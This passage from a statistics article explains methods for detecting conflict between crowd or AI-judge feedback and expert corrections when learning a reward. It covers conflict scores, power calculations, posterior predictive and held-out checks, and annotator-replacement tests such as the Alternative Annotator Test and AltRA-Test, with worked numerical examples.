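### Looking for a particular kind of conflict

The checks so far measure conflict in general. An analyst often has a more specific suspicion, for example that the crowd overrates agreeableness. Nott and colleagues' 2019 method makes it possible to test for one kind of conflict at a time. The analyst adds an adjustable setting λ to the prior and measures how quickly the data would become more probable if λ moved away from its original value λ₀:

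S(y) = d/dλ log P(y | λ), evaluated at λ = λ₀

This quantity is a score, and it equals the average, over the posterior for θ, of the rate at which the log prior changes with λ. When the posterior is far in the tail of the prior, a small change in λ in the right direction makes the prior much more compatible with the data, so the score is large. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose score is at least as large as the real dataset's.

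The types of conflict the score detects depend on how λ changes the expert prior. If λ widens the prior, the score grows with the squared gap between the crowd's and experts' estimates, and the running example again gives a p-value of 0.0014. If λ shifts the prior's centre upwards, the score is large only when the crowd's estimate is higher than the experts', so the p-value is one-sided and falls to 0.0007. This smaller p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the data.

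In *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies*, Yang, Nott and Presanis (2025) combine this score with the node-split. Their procedure sets one source aside and fits the model to the rest. For each draw from that fit, it holds the shared parameters fixed, fits the model to the source set aside, and takes one draw of that source's own parameter. It then compares the score at this draw with scores simulated from the prior. Each draw yields a p-value. These p-values depend on one another, and Yang and colleagues try two ways to combine them: an upper bound that holds under any dependence, and a half-Cauchy test, which gives extra weight to very small p-values.

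They tried this on simulated measurements. One simulation had five groups of ten observations, with one group's average set far from the others. Another had thirty groups of fifty, with three groups' averages set apart.

| Groups tested | Half-Cauchy | Upper bound | Node-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5, average set to 15 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| 1 of 5, average set to 20 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
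| Same group, no conflict added | 0.998 | 0.586 | 0.351 |
| 3 of 30, averages set to 20 | 0.036–0.052 | 0.056–0.072 | 0.035–0.043 |

The methods performed about equally well, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that theirs beats the node-split on such a simple problem. The results come from individual simulated datasets, so they don't show how often each method misses a conflict or raises a false alarm. The score method has a clearer advantage in their influenza model, where the separate parts contained too little information for a node-split to work well. Its main drawback is computing time, since it refits part of the model for every draw.

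To apply the method to rewards, the analyst has to state how far the crowd's θ could reasonably differ from the experts'. Ordinary pooling assumes that this difference is zero. Stating an allowed difference is useful even without the score. If the analyst regards differences with a standard deviation of 0.2 as harmless, the forecast's standard deviation rises to √(0.25² + 0.02² + 0.2²), or 0.32, and z falls from 3.19 to 2.5, which is still surprising.

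### How much expert evidence the check needs

A project with millions of cheap labels still can't detect a small conflict, because almost all of the uncertainty in the gap comes from the expert feedback. The table gives z for a gap of 0.8 with different amounts of each kind of feedback.

| Expert corrections | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | Unlimited comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
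| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 160 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.4 |

With forty corrections, z can't rise above 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 however many people click, because more clicks make the crowd's value more precise but don't narrow the experts' distribution. Evans and Jang prove more generally that, as the data grow, their p-value converges to a limit that measures how surprising the true parameter value is under the prior.

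With only ten corrections, z is 1.6 and the p-value is 0.11, so an analyst using the usual 0.05 threshold would find no conflict, even though the gap is the same size as before. The 95% interval for the gap shows the uncertainty more clearly. With ten corrections it runs from −0.18 to 1.78, which includes both perfect agreement and a gap twice the observed size. With forty it runs from 0.31 to 1.29.

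The analyst can work out in advance how many corrections to buy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given gap at the 0.05 level, the gap has to be 2.80 times its standard error (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Each correction supplies about 0.4 units of information, and the crowd's standard error is 0.02, so the number of corrections needed is

n = 1 / ( 0.4 × ( (gap / 2.80)² − 0.02² ) )

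Reliably detecting a gap of 0.8 requires 31 corrections, a gap of 0.3 about 226, and a gap of 0.1 nearly 2,900. With the forty corrections in the example, the check can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 or more. Similarly, Penn writes that prior-data conflict checks in clinical trials typically lack the power to support a yes-or-no decision, and recommends treating the result as a matter of degree.

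These numbers are correct only if the experts' standard error is. Suppose the forty corrections came from four specialists who made ten each, and that corrections by the same person were correlated at 0.2. The variance would be 2.8 times as large, the standard error would rise from 0.25 to 0.42, and z would drop to 1.9. An analyst who ignored the correlation would report borderline evidence of a conflict as strong evidence.

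Vague expert evidence makes the problem worse. Presanis and colleagues point out that the check has little use under a very diffuse prior, because almost any data look plausible. If the experts' evidence carried only as much information as one correction, their standard error would be about 1.6. A crowd estimate as high as +2.5 would then pass, although it is 3 units away from the experts' −0.5. Vague evidence had this effect in the influenza example, where blood-test data from small samples of adults left the number of symptomatic infections so uncertain that the node-split found no conflict in those age groups. A pass therefore shows agreement only if the check could have detected a disagreement large enough to matter.

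When both sources are large, a check can detect conflicts too small to matter. Evans, Guttman and Li (2017), in *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference with a Dirichlet prior*, discuss a dataset of 8,766 people in which a standard test overwhelmingly rejects the hypothesis that blood type and stomach disease are unrelated. Yet the proportions estimated with and without assuming a relationship never differ by more than 0.012. Evans et al. recommend deciding beforehand what size of difference matters in practice. For rewards, this advice applies mainly to comparisons between two cheap sources. If a crowd and an AI judge each supplied 10,000 comparisons, a gap of 0.08 would give z = 2.8, even though they would differ by only about two percentage points in how often they choose the more agreeable reply.

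### Putting both sources on the same scale

Two estimates of θ can be meaningfully compared only if they use the same units. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward weight affects choices only through its product with the rationality coefficient β. Careless raters who value agreeableness a lot can therefore produce the same choices as careful raters who value it a little.

Suppose the crowd's estimate were +0.3 and the specialists' +1.1. The gap would be 0.8 and z would be 3.19, as in the running example. But if the crowd's β were about 0.27 instead of 1, its true θ would also be 1.1 and there would be no conflict. The two groups would have the same values and differ only in how reliably they act on them.

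In the actual example, the estimates have opposite signs, so no positive value of β can reconcile them. The specialists' estimate lies 2.0 standard errors below zero, and z stays above 2.0 whatever positive values the two coefficients take. A difference in sign is therefore better evidence of a real conflict than a difference in size, if both estimates are clearly different from zero.

The analyst can put both sources on the same scale by measuring them against a property they are both known to value. In the example, accuracy has weight 1 by definition, so the analyst can estimate a source's β from its choices between replies that differ in accuracy. The crowd's comparisons can't be used for this because both replies in every pair are equally accurate. With more varied pairs, the analyst could estimate a weight for each property and divide the agreeableness weight by the accuracy weight to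 get θ. If the crowd's raw weights were 0.5 for accuracy and 0.15 for agreeableness, and the specialists' were 2.0 and 0.6, the raw weights would differ by a factor of four, but θ would be 0.3 for both sources. In the node-split, the analyst can compute this ratio for each source in every draw and compare the ratios, which also carries the uncertainty about β into the final p-value.

Raw reward scores also have an arbitrary zero point, so an analyst should compare two reward models on the difference in reward between two replies, not on the score of a single reply.

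### Rewards with many features

A realistic reward depends on many properties of a reply, such as length, tone and format, and the sources could conflict on any of them. Testing each property separately leads to false alarms. If there is no real conflict, fifty independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 92% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For fifty features the threshold becomes 0.001, and the running example, with a p-value of 0.0014, would no longer count as a conflict. The same correction applied to Yang and colleagues' thirty groups would miss all three conflicts they had planted. Testing every feature therefore reduces power, which is usually already limited by the expert evidence. An analyst who already suspects a few features, perhaps because earlier crowds overrated them, does better to name them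 in advance and test only those.

It is also possible to test all the features together. If Δ is the list of gaps and V is the covariance matrix of their errors, the analyst calculates

X² = Δᵀ V⁻¹ Δ

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are features. For a single feature, X² is just z². This global test is good at finding many small gaps. Ten independent gaps with z = 1.6 would each pass on their own, but together they give a p-value of 0.004. It is much worse at finding one large gap among many features that agree. If the other features varied only as much as chance predicts, the running example's conflict would give a p-value of about 0.04 among ten features and 0.17 among fifty.

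In *Conflict diagnostics for evidence synthesis in a multiple testing framework*, Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues (2018) use both kinds of test. For individual gaps, they compare each z with the distribution of the largest z that chance would produce, allowing for correlation between the gaps. In a model of HIV prevalence in Poland, the global test gave a p-value of 0.001, which is strong evidence of a conflict somewhere. The two smallest individual p-values were 0.008 and 0.039, but neither was below 0.05 after the correction. An analyst of feedback could likewise have good evidence that the crowd and the experts disagree but no firm evidence about which feature they disagree on.

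The result also depends on how the analyst divides the evidence. In a second example, Presanis and colleagues combined 24 trials of programmes to help people stop smoking. One way of splitting the trials gave a 95% probability of no conflict, and another gave 23%. Conflicting evidence can be detected only if it ends up on different sides of the split. If half the specialists agreed with the crowd and the other half strongly disagreed, combining their feedback into one expert posterior would hide the disagreement among the specialists and could make the crowd look acceptable. Splitting the expert feedback by specialist, or the cheap feedback into clicks and AI judgments, can reveal conflicts that a single comparison between cheap and expert feedback would miss, but requires more tests.

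Finally, a small set of corrections can't cover many features. If no specialist changed the length of a reply, the corrections contain no information about the weight on length, and the expert posterior for that weight equals the original prior. The check will then pass for length regardless of what the crowd prefers. Forty corrections can inform at most forty independent combinations of features, and they usually inform fewer because specialists tend to correct the same faults repeatedly. The power calculation therefore has to cover each feature separately, and it may show that the specialists need to review replies chosen to vary in the properties the crowd is most likely to misjudge.

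## Posterior predictive checks aimed at the expert data

Prior-data conflict checks compare the two sources before pooling. When a project already has a pooled reward, the analyst can test it with a posterior predictive check, which simulates feedback from the reward and compares the simulation with the feedback people gave. Yang and colleagues describe this as the most widely used way to check a Bayesian model. It can detect a conflict between the crowd and the experts only if the analyst compares the right summary of the data.

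### How the check works

Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, gave the check its general form. For pooled feedback it has four steps:

1. Fit the pooled model to all the feedback and draw a value of θ from the reward posterior.
2. Use that θ and the choice model to simulate a complete new set of feedback, with 10,000 crowd comparisons and forty corrections.
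3. Compute a discrepancy, the summary that the check compares, for the real feedback and for the simulated feedback.
4. Repeat this for thousands of draws and count how often the simulated discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

The share from the last step is the posterior predictive p-value:

p = Pr( D(Y, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | y )

Here y is the real feedback, Y is the simulated feedback and D is the discrepancy. D can depend on θ as well as on the data, so it can measure how badly a particular reward function predicts people's choices. The analyst also decides what stays fixed across simulations, such as the number of corrections and the drafts the specialists worked on.

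The same simulations can be reused for any number of discrepancies, so trying another one takes almost no extra work. Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the simulated values against the real one whenever possible, because a plot also shows how large the misfit is and where it lies.

### The same fit can pass or fail

In the running example, the pooled estimate of θ is 0.295, with a standard error of 0.020. Suppose the discrepancy is the estimate of θ from the crowd's comparisons alone. The simulated crowd estimates centre on 0.295, with a standard deviation of √(0.020² + 0.020²), or 0.028. The model easily passes this check, because the real crowd estimate is 0.300, which gives a z of 0.18 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.86.

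The experts' estimate in the same simulations also centres on 0.295, but with a standard deviation of √(0.25² + 0.02²), or 0.251. The real experts' estimate is −0.5, which gives z = 3.17 and a p-value of about 0.0015, so the model fails this check.

The first check passes because the crowd supplied 99.4% of the weight in the pooled estimate, so the check compares the crowd almost entirely with itself.

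Many analysts would instead start with a measure of overall fit, such as the average log loss. The log loss of a choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it is high when the model predicts badly. The average log loss over all 10,040 labels is 0.682, and the simulations also average 0.682. The p-value is about 0.5, so by this measure the model appears to fit as well as it could.

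For the specialists' forty corrections alone, the average log loss is 0.77, although the pooled model predicts about 0.68. Predicting 50% for every choice would give 0.69, so the pooled reward does worse than chance on these corrections. Averaged over all the labels, the gap between observed and predicted loss shrinks to 0.0004 per label, well below the ordinary sampling variation of about 0.0015.

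Collecting more corrections wouldn't fix the overall check. In a Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward, the total log loss at the best-fitting θ always equals the total that the model predicts. If the corrections fit worse than expected, the crowd's comparisons must fit better than expected by the same amount. The p-value would therefore stay near 0.5 even if there were as many corrections as comparisons.

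*Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016) calls a summary of the whole dataset an "omnibus" discrepancy and a summary of one component a "targeted" one. It treats both as legitimate, but the targeted kind is far more useful for finding a conflict between sources. Gelman and colleagues' example, a model of death rates among insured people aged 35 to 64, shows the difference on real data. Two omnibus measures gave borderline p-values of 10% and 6%, while a plot by age showed that the misfit was much worse at the older ages.

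### Discrepancies suited to rewards

Reward-learning researchers already compute several quantities that an analyst could use as discrepancies for learned rewards, though no standard list exists. The table applies four of them to the specialists' corrections, of which 14 raised agreeableness and 26 lowered it.

| Discrepancy | Pooled model predicts | Specialists' corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Feature count: average change in agreeableness | +0.25 | −0.39 |
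| Likelihood: average log loss | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Direction: corrections that raise agreeableness | 24 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Regret: average reward given up | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A feature count measures how much of each feature appears in the expert's behaviour, such as the number of steps a robot takes on a rug. If a check on these counts fails, it shows which feature is causing the problem. Passing the check is weak evidence, however, because many different reward functions can lead to the same feature counts, as *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) points out.

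A discrepancy based on the likelihood takes into account everything the experts did. For a demonstration, *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) computes the likelihood by multiplying the noisy-rational probabilities of the individual actions. The discrepancy is the negative logarithm of this product. It can show that the pooled reward explains a demonstration badly even when the analyst has no particular feature in mind, but it doesn't identify what is wrong.

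The direction of corrections is the simplest discrepancy and the easiest to explain to the specialists. It ignores the size of each edit, which means that many trivial edits can outweigh a few important ones. The feature count gives large edits more weight.

Regret is the learned reward of the best available option minus the learned reward of the option the expert chose. Researchers often test methods in settings where they know the true reward. For example, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares each learned reward with the true one. With real people the true reward is unknown, so regret measures how much the experts appear to sacrifice if the learned reward is correct. Some regret is normal because the choice model lets people make mistakes, so the analyst compares the experts' regret with that of simulated experts. Regret has the advantage of being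 in units of reward, so a disagreement over options that the learned reward scores almost equally adds little to it.

In this example all four discrepancies give a z of slightly over 3, because with one feature and edits of equal size they all depend on the same number, 14. In other cases they can differ sharply. Suppose the crowd couldn't recognise flattery and split its comparisons evenly, which would put the pooled θ at about zero. The model would then give every correction a probability of one half, so the log loss would be 0.69 and the regret zero whatever the specialists did. The log loss and regret checks would therefore pass even if all forty corrections lowered agreeableness. The direction check would clearly fail, since under the model about 20 of the 40 would be expected to raise it.

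A sensible minimum is therefore to run a direction or feature-count check on each feature the analyst suspects, and to compute the log loss on the expert data to catch problems the analyst didn't anticipate.

### Using the expert data twice

A posterior predictive check tests the model on the same expert feedback used to fit it. Fitting has already pulled the model towards the experts, so their data look less surprising than they should.

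Suppose the crowd had made only about 65 comparisons, so that both sources had a standard error of 0.25. The pooled estimate would be −0.1, halfway between the two sources' estimates, with a standard error of 0.18. The simulated expert estimates would centre on −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the real estimate of −0.5 would give z = 1.31 and a p-value of about 0.19. A node-split, which keeps the sources separate, would give z = 2.26 and a p-value of about 0.024. The posterior predictive check would therefore miss a conflict that the node-split detects at the usual 0.05 threshold.

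Under the normal approximation with a flat prior, a simple formula connects the two. If s is the share of the pooled weight that comes from the source under test, then

z (predictive check) = z (node-split) × √((1 − s) / (1 + s))

| Source tested | Share of weight, s | Node-split z | Predictive check z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, running example | 0.6% | 3.19 | 3.17 |
| Experts, equal standard errors | 50% | 2.26 | 1.31 |
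| Crowd, running example | 99.4% | 3.19 | 0.18 |

Double use therefore matters little when the expert feedback is heavily outweighed, which is when pooling does the most damage. It becomes serious when the experts have more influence, which can happen for a single feature. If only the specialists' corrections varied the length of replies, they alone would determine the weight on length. Their share would be 100%, so a check of their estimate for that weight could never fail.

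*Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) describes a general version of this weakness, crediting earlier work by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura. When the discrepancy varies closely with the fitted parameter, the p-value approaches 0.5 as the data grow, whether or not the model is right. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022) reports the same weakness in simulations that fitted a Poisson model to counts that varied far more than the model allows. With the mean as the discrepancy, the ordinary check almost never rejected the model, even with 5,000 observations.

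Flexible models make the problem worse because they can memorise the data. Moran and colleagues fitted topic models with more and more topics to *New York Times* articles. At 1,000 topics the model had essentially memorised the articles, yet the ordinary p-value was still close to 0.5. A check on held-out text began to reject the model beyond 200 topics. A large neural reward model could probably memorise forty corrections and pass any check on those forty, while still scoring new replies as the crowd would.

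Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Bayarri and Castellanos (2007), in *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models*, argue that a small p-value is safe evidence against the model, but that a value such as 0.4 doesn't always show that the model fits. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, sees no calibration problem, because the p-value is the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data. He also prefers graphs to p-values. Under either view, an analyst can act on a small p-value. But Bayarri and Castellanos's warning matters more when an analyst uses a larger p-value to justify pooling.

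### Keeping the expert data out of the fit

The simplest remedy is a prior-data conflict check with the crowd's evidence as the prior, which gives the same z as the node-split. Presanis and colleagues note that the node-split and a cross-validated predictive check are mathematically the same test under certain conditions. All forty corrections remain available for testing. The check applies to the crowd's reward and not to the pooled one, but this drawback is small when the experts carry 0.6% of the weight, because the two rewards are then almost identical.

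If the experts carry more weight, or a flexible reward model has to be trained on their feedback, the analyst may want to test a model that has been fitted to some of the expert data. A held-out check fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Moran and colleagues and Li and Huggins developed this check independently, and both prove that, for a broad class of discrepancies, its p-values are valid in large samples when the model is correct. The held-out check can also be much more sensitive than the ordinary one. In one of Moran and colleagues' simulations, it rejected a wrong model 63.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary check.

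With few experts, however, holding out some of their data leaves little expert data for the fit. The next table covers the case where the crowd's 10,000 comparisons stay in the fit and the held-out corrections also imply θ = −0.5.

| Corrections held out | Corrections used in the fit | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 3.19 | 0.0014 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.25 | 0.024 |
| 12 | 28 | 1.74 | 0.08 |

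For small datasets, Li and Huggins recommend using about 50% or 70% of the data for fitting, which corresponds to the last two rows. In the last row, the check would miss the conflict at the 0.05 threshold. The result also depends on which corrections the analyst holds out. With twenty held out, z would fall between about 0.9 and 3.6 in 95% of random splits, and roughly a third of splits would give a p-value above 0.05. An analyst should therefore fix the split in advance, since trying several and reporting one makes the p-value invalid.

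Splitting the data doesn't fix a badly chosen discrepancy either. Li and Huggins prove that, with enough data, their basic check is sure to detect a wrong model if the model can't reproduce the discrepancy's long-run average. If the model can reproduce it, the chance of detection may stay low however much data there is. A pooled reward reproduces the overall log loss, so a check using a random split of all 10,040 labels would miss the conflict, as the ordinary check did.

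How to split the expert data depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Suppose four specialists made ten corrections each. Holding out some corrections from every specialist tests whether the model predicts more work from the same people. Holding out whole specialists tests whether it works for new ones, which is usually the more important question, but leaves very few people for fitting and testing. Removing one correction at a time and refitting is less useful here, because the other 39 are still in the fit and the pooled model gives a correction that lowers agreeableness a probability of 41%, so no single correction can look surprising.

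Li and Huggins also propose a "divided" check, which splits the data into many parts, runs a held-out check on each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. It can detect subtler faults, but it needs a lot of data. By their rule of thumb, forty corrections would make about six parts, each with only about three held-out corrections.

Partial posterior predictive checks avoid splitting. They remove from the fit only the information that the discrepancy T uses:

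P(θ | y without T) ∝ P(y | θ) · P(θ) / P(T(y) | θ)

If T is the experts' estimate of θ, dividing by its probability cancels everything the experts contributed and leaves the posterior from the crowd alone. The check then gives the same z as the node-split, with all forty corrections in use. If T covers only part of the expert evidence, such as edits to tone, the rest of that evidence can stay in the fit. However, the analyst has to calculate the probability of T under every θ, and repeat the calculation for each new discrepancy. This is easy for a count of corrections but hard for the regret of a long demonstration.

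A final option is to recalibrate the ordinary p-value. The analyst simulates many complete datasets from the pooled model, refits the model to each, and finds where the real p-value falls among the simulated ones. In the example with equal standard errors, this would turn the misleading 0.19 back into 0.024. Recalibration uses every correction, but refitting a large reward model thousands of times may take too much compute. Moran and colleagues also show that recalibration can't help when the p-value stays near 0.5 whatever the data, as it does for the overall log loss.

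### Few published examples for learned rewards

Formal posterior predictive checks seem to be rare in inverse reinforcement learning, which learns rewards from demonstrations, and in preference learning for language models. Some researchers make informal comparisons. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) compares simulated reaching movements with the original ones by eye. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (2020), which infers what guppies value from how they swim, provides animations of real and simulated fish.

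One reason may be that the usual reward model has no posterior to draw from. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises standard reward models for producing a single, overconfident score. But an analyst can run a rough version of the check by simulating choices from that one reward. In the running example, this shortcut changes z only from 3.17 to 3.18, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of corrections. It is less safe when the reward model is very uncertain about the replies the experts reviewed.

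Statisticians who study rankings and choices have used these checks for longer. *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models* (2020) traces them to 1999. *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018) presents graphical checks for consumer choice models, covering the whole model, each alternative and each variable. The best template for comparing sources is probably *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015). Its discrepancy measure counts how often people prefer one item to another, and the check is run separately on different groups of rankers to test whether one model fits them all. Replacing those groups with crowd workers and specialists would give the kind of check described here.

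The closest work in reward learning is *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), in which a robot estimates the rationality coefficient β together with the reward. Suppose a person keeps pushing the robot's arm so that it carries a cup closer to the table, but none of the robot's possible reward functions includes distance from the table. No reward explains the pushes well, so the estimated β falls, and the robot treats the low value as evidence that its reward functions don't capture what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mistake a missing feature for slight noise in the person's behaviour, especially when the robot has many reward functions to choose from.

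The same mistake could weaken a predictive check on pooled feedback. If the analyst estimates a separate β for the specialists, the model can fit their corrections as nearly random. It would then predict that about 20 of the 40 corrections raise agreeableness, instead of 24, and z would fall from 3.17 to about 2. The analyst should therefore also check the estimated β, since a value near zero would mean that careful specialists were editing at random.

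## Held-out expert agreement tests

A standard reward model has no posterior, so prior-data conflict checks and posterior predictive checks are awkward to run on it. A held-out expert agreement test doesn't need a posterior. The analyst keeps some expert judgments out of the fitting and counts how often the cheap labels, or a reward model trained on them, match those judgments.

In the running example, a reward model trained on the crowd's comparisons always scores the more agreeable of two equally accurate replies higher. The specialists made the reply more agreeable in only 14 of their 40 corrections, so the reward model matches their judgment 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

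Testing crowd labels against specialist labels shows less disagreement than testing the reward model trained on the crowd labels. If specialists and crowd workers judged the same pairs of equally accurate replies, each 1.3 units apart in agreeableness, the choice model predicts that a single crowd label would match a single specialist's label on 47% of pairs. The crowd-trained reward model would match it on only 34%. Randomness in individual workers' choices pulls the label agreement rate towards 50%, but it largely averages out in training. An analyst who suspects that crowd workers share a lean should therefore test the reward model as well as the labels.

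### How often experts agree with each other

A raw agreement rate means little unless the analyst knows how often experts agree with each other. In the example above, two specialists would agree on only 55% of the pairs, so the crowd's 47% is 8 points below that ceiling.

*TripScore* (2025), which develops a reward for AI-written travel plans, shows how to make the adjustment. Pairs of human annotators agreed 71.7% of the time, and the model agreed with a human 60.3% of the time. The calculation assumes that each person gives some underlying verdict with probability r and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 other verdicts at random:

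agreement between two people = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

agreement between model and person = r · r_model + (1 − r)(1 − r_model) / (K − 1)

With three possible verdicts, r is 0.84 and r_model is 0.69, so the model reaches about 82% of the human level. The formula also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they share a mistake, the calculation counts it as part of the underlying verdict.

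If experts agree with each other on 75% of two-way comparisons and with the cheap labels on 66%, the same formulas imply that an expert gives the underlying verdict 85% of the time and a cheap label matches it 73% of the time.

A cheap source can look better than it is when its agreement with the experts' consensus is compared with the experts' agreement with one another. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated more strongly with the average of 16 experts than the experts' scores correlated with one another. But averaging 16 people removes much of their individual noise, so the average is easier to match than any one expert. If experts agree with one another 75% of the time and with their consensus 85% of the time, a cheap source that matches the consensus 80% of the time would seem to beat the experts, even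 though it does worse than a typical expert. A fair comparison scores both the cheap source and an expert against the consensus of the other experts.

Lopsided labels can also make raw agreement misleading. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of AI judges, a baseline that always gave the most common label reached 66.0% accuracy, and only one judge beat it. Most human labels for safety and truthfulness were ties, and the judges called far fewer ties than people did. Kappa helps expose the problem because it corrects for chance agreement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared AI judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. Two of the judges had almost the same raw agreement, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27.

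Agreement among cheap sources can't replace expert labels. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed more with each other (kappa 0.46) than with people (kappa 0.28).

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the fair comparison into a formal procedure for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test has four steps:

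1. Leave one annotator out. On each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators whose label the AI matches, and the same share for the annotator left out. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings instead.)
2. Give the AI a point if its share is at least as high as the annotator's, and give the annotator a point if theirs is at least as high as the AI's. A tie gives both a point. The average points per item are the two advantage probabilities.
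3. Test whether the AI's advantage probability is higher than the annotator's minus a margin ε, which allows for the AI being cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators the AI beats, and the AI passes if it is at least one half.

The third step is a one-sided paired t-test. If d is the annotator's point minus the AI's point on an item, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n items, then

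t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

and the AI wins if t is far enough below zero. With fewer than 30 items, Calderon and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't assume normality.

Suppose three specialists label 100 items and the analyst leaves out one of them, Ana. She is closer to the other two on 18 items, the AI is closer on 12, and they tie on the other 70. The advantage probabilities are 0.88 for Ana and 0.82 for the AI, and the per-item differences have a mean d̄ of 0.06 and a standard deviation s of 0.55. With a margin of 0.2, t is −2.6 and the p-value is 0.006, so the AI wins. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value is 0.23 and the AI doesn't win. Ana agreed with her colleagues slightly more than the AI did, so a win means only that the AI's shortfall is smaller than the margin.

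Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. Across their ten datasets, nearly all AI judges passed with margins above 0.3 and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. Analysts therefore need to justify their choice of margin in writing before they see the results.

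The correction in the fourth step is the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as they do here because each annotator also serves as a reference for the others. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position i with

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m)

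For three annotators, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the p-values for the other two specialists were 0.015 and 0.20, the AI would beat two of the three and pass with a winning rate of 0.67.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six AI models passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two AI conversations. MT-Bench is the dataset most like the comparisons used to train reward models, but it had only three annotators, who each judged about 82 items on average.

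### When there is only one expert

Many projects can afford only one specialist, and one person's labels can't show how often specialists agree. Calderon and colleagues offer a single-expert variant for this case, which uses the specialist's labels as the reference and compares how well the AI and non-experts match them. The rest of the test stays the same.

The single-expert variant is useful for deciding whether an AI judge or a crowd should label the remaining items. But a pass shows only that the AI agrees with the expert about as well as those particular non-experts do. If the non-experts are careless, a poor AI judge can pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't prevent this and ask researchers to report who the annotators were and how well they agreed.

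Lopsided labels can also produce a misleading pass. In one dataset of summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. A small model from Mistral passed because it also gave the top score most of the time, while stronger models that used the whole scale failed. To correct for this, Calderon and colleagues propose weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

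### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same people to label the whole test set. Crowd platforms rarely assign labeling this way, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It requires at least three human labels per item but doesn't use the annotators' identities.

The method is a paired bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many resampled versions of the data. Each round draws items at random with replacement and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a second copy of these panels in which the AI's label replaces one of the three. The analyst measures agreement within the all-human panels, R_h, and within the mixed panels, R_m. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Each round gives an adjusted gap:

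adjusted gap = R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

The AI passes if at least 95% of the rounds, roughly speaking, give a gap above zero. (For panels of k labels, the margin shrinks by a factor of 3/k, because replacing one label out of many changes the agreement less.)

The last term is an adaptive margin, which lets the AI increase the humans' disagreement by up to a tenth, so an AI judge has less room for error where people agree strongly. The margin is about 0.07 on MultiPref, where human agreement was 0.28, but only 0.01 on a dataset of loneliness ratings with agreement of 0.90.

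Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated annotators with known error rates. With 100 items, AI judges that were more accurate than the humans passed 88% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5%. With 200 items, the more accurate judges passed 98% of the time. The test also distinguished better from worse judges more reliably than the Alternative Annotator Test did.

They then tested 18 AI models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that let them reason first, the models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each pair raised this to 95, or 47%. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. Judges that passed with 300 items often needed only about 100.

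One image dataset came with independent correct answers to check the test's verdicts against. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average human, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

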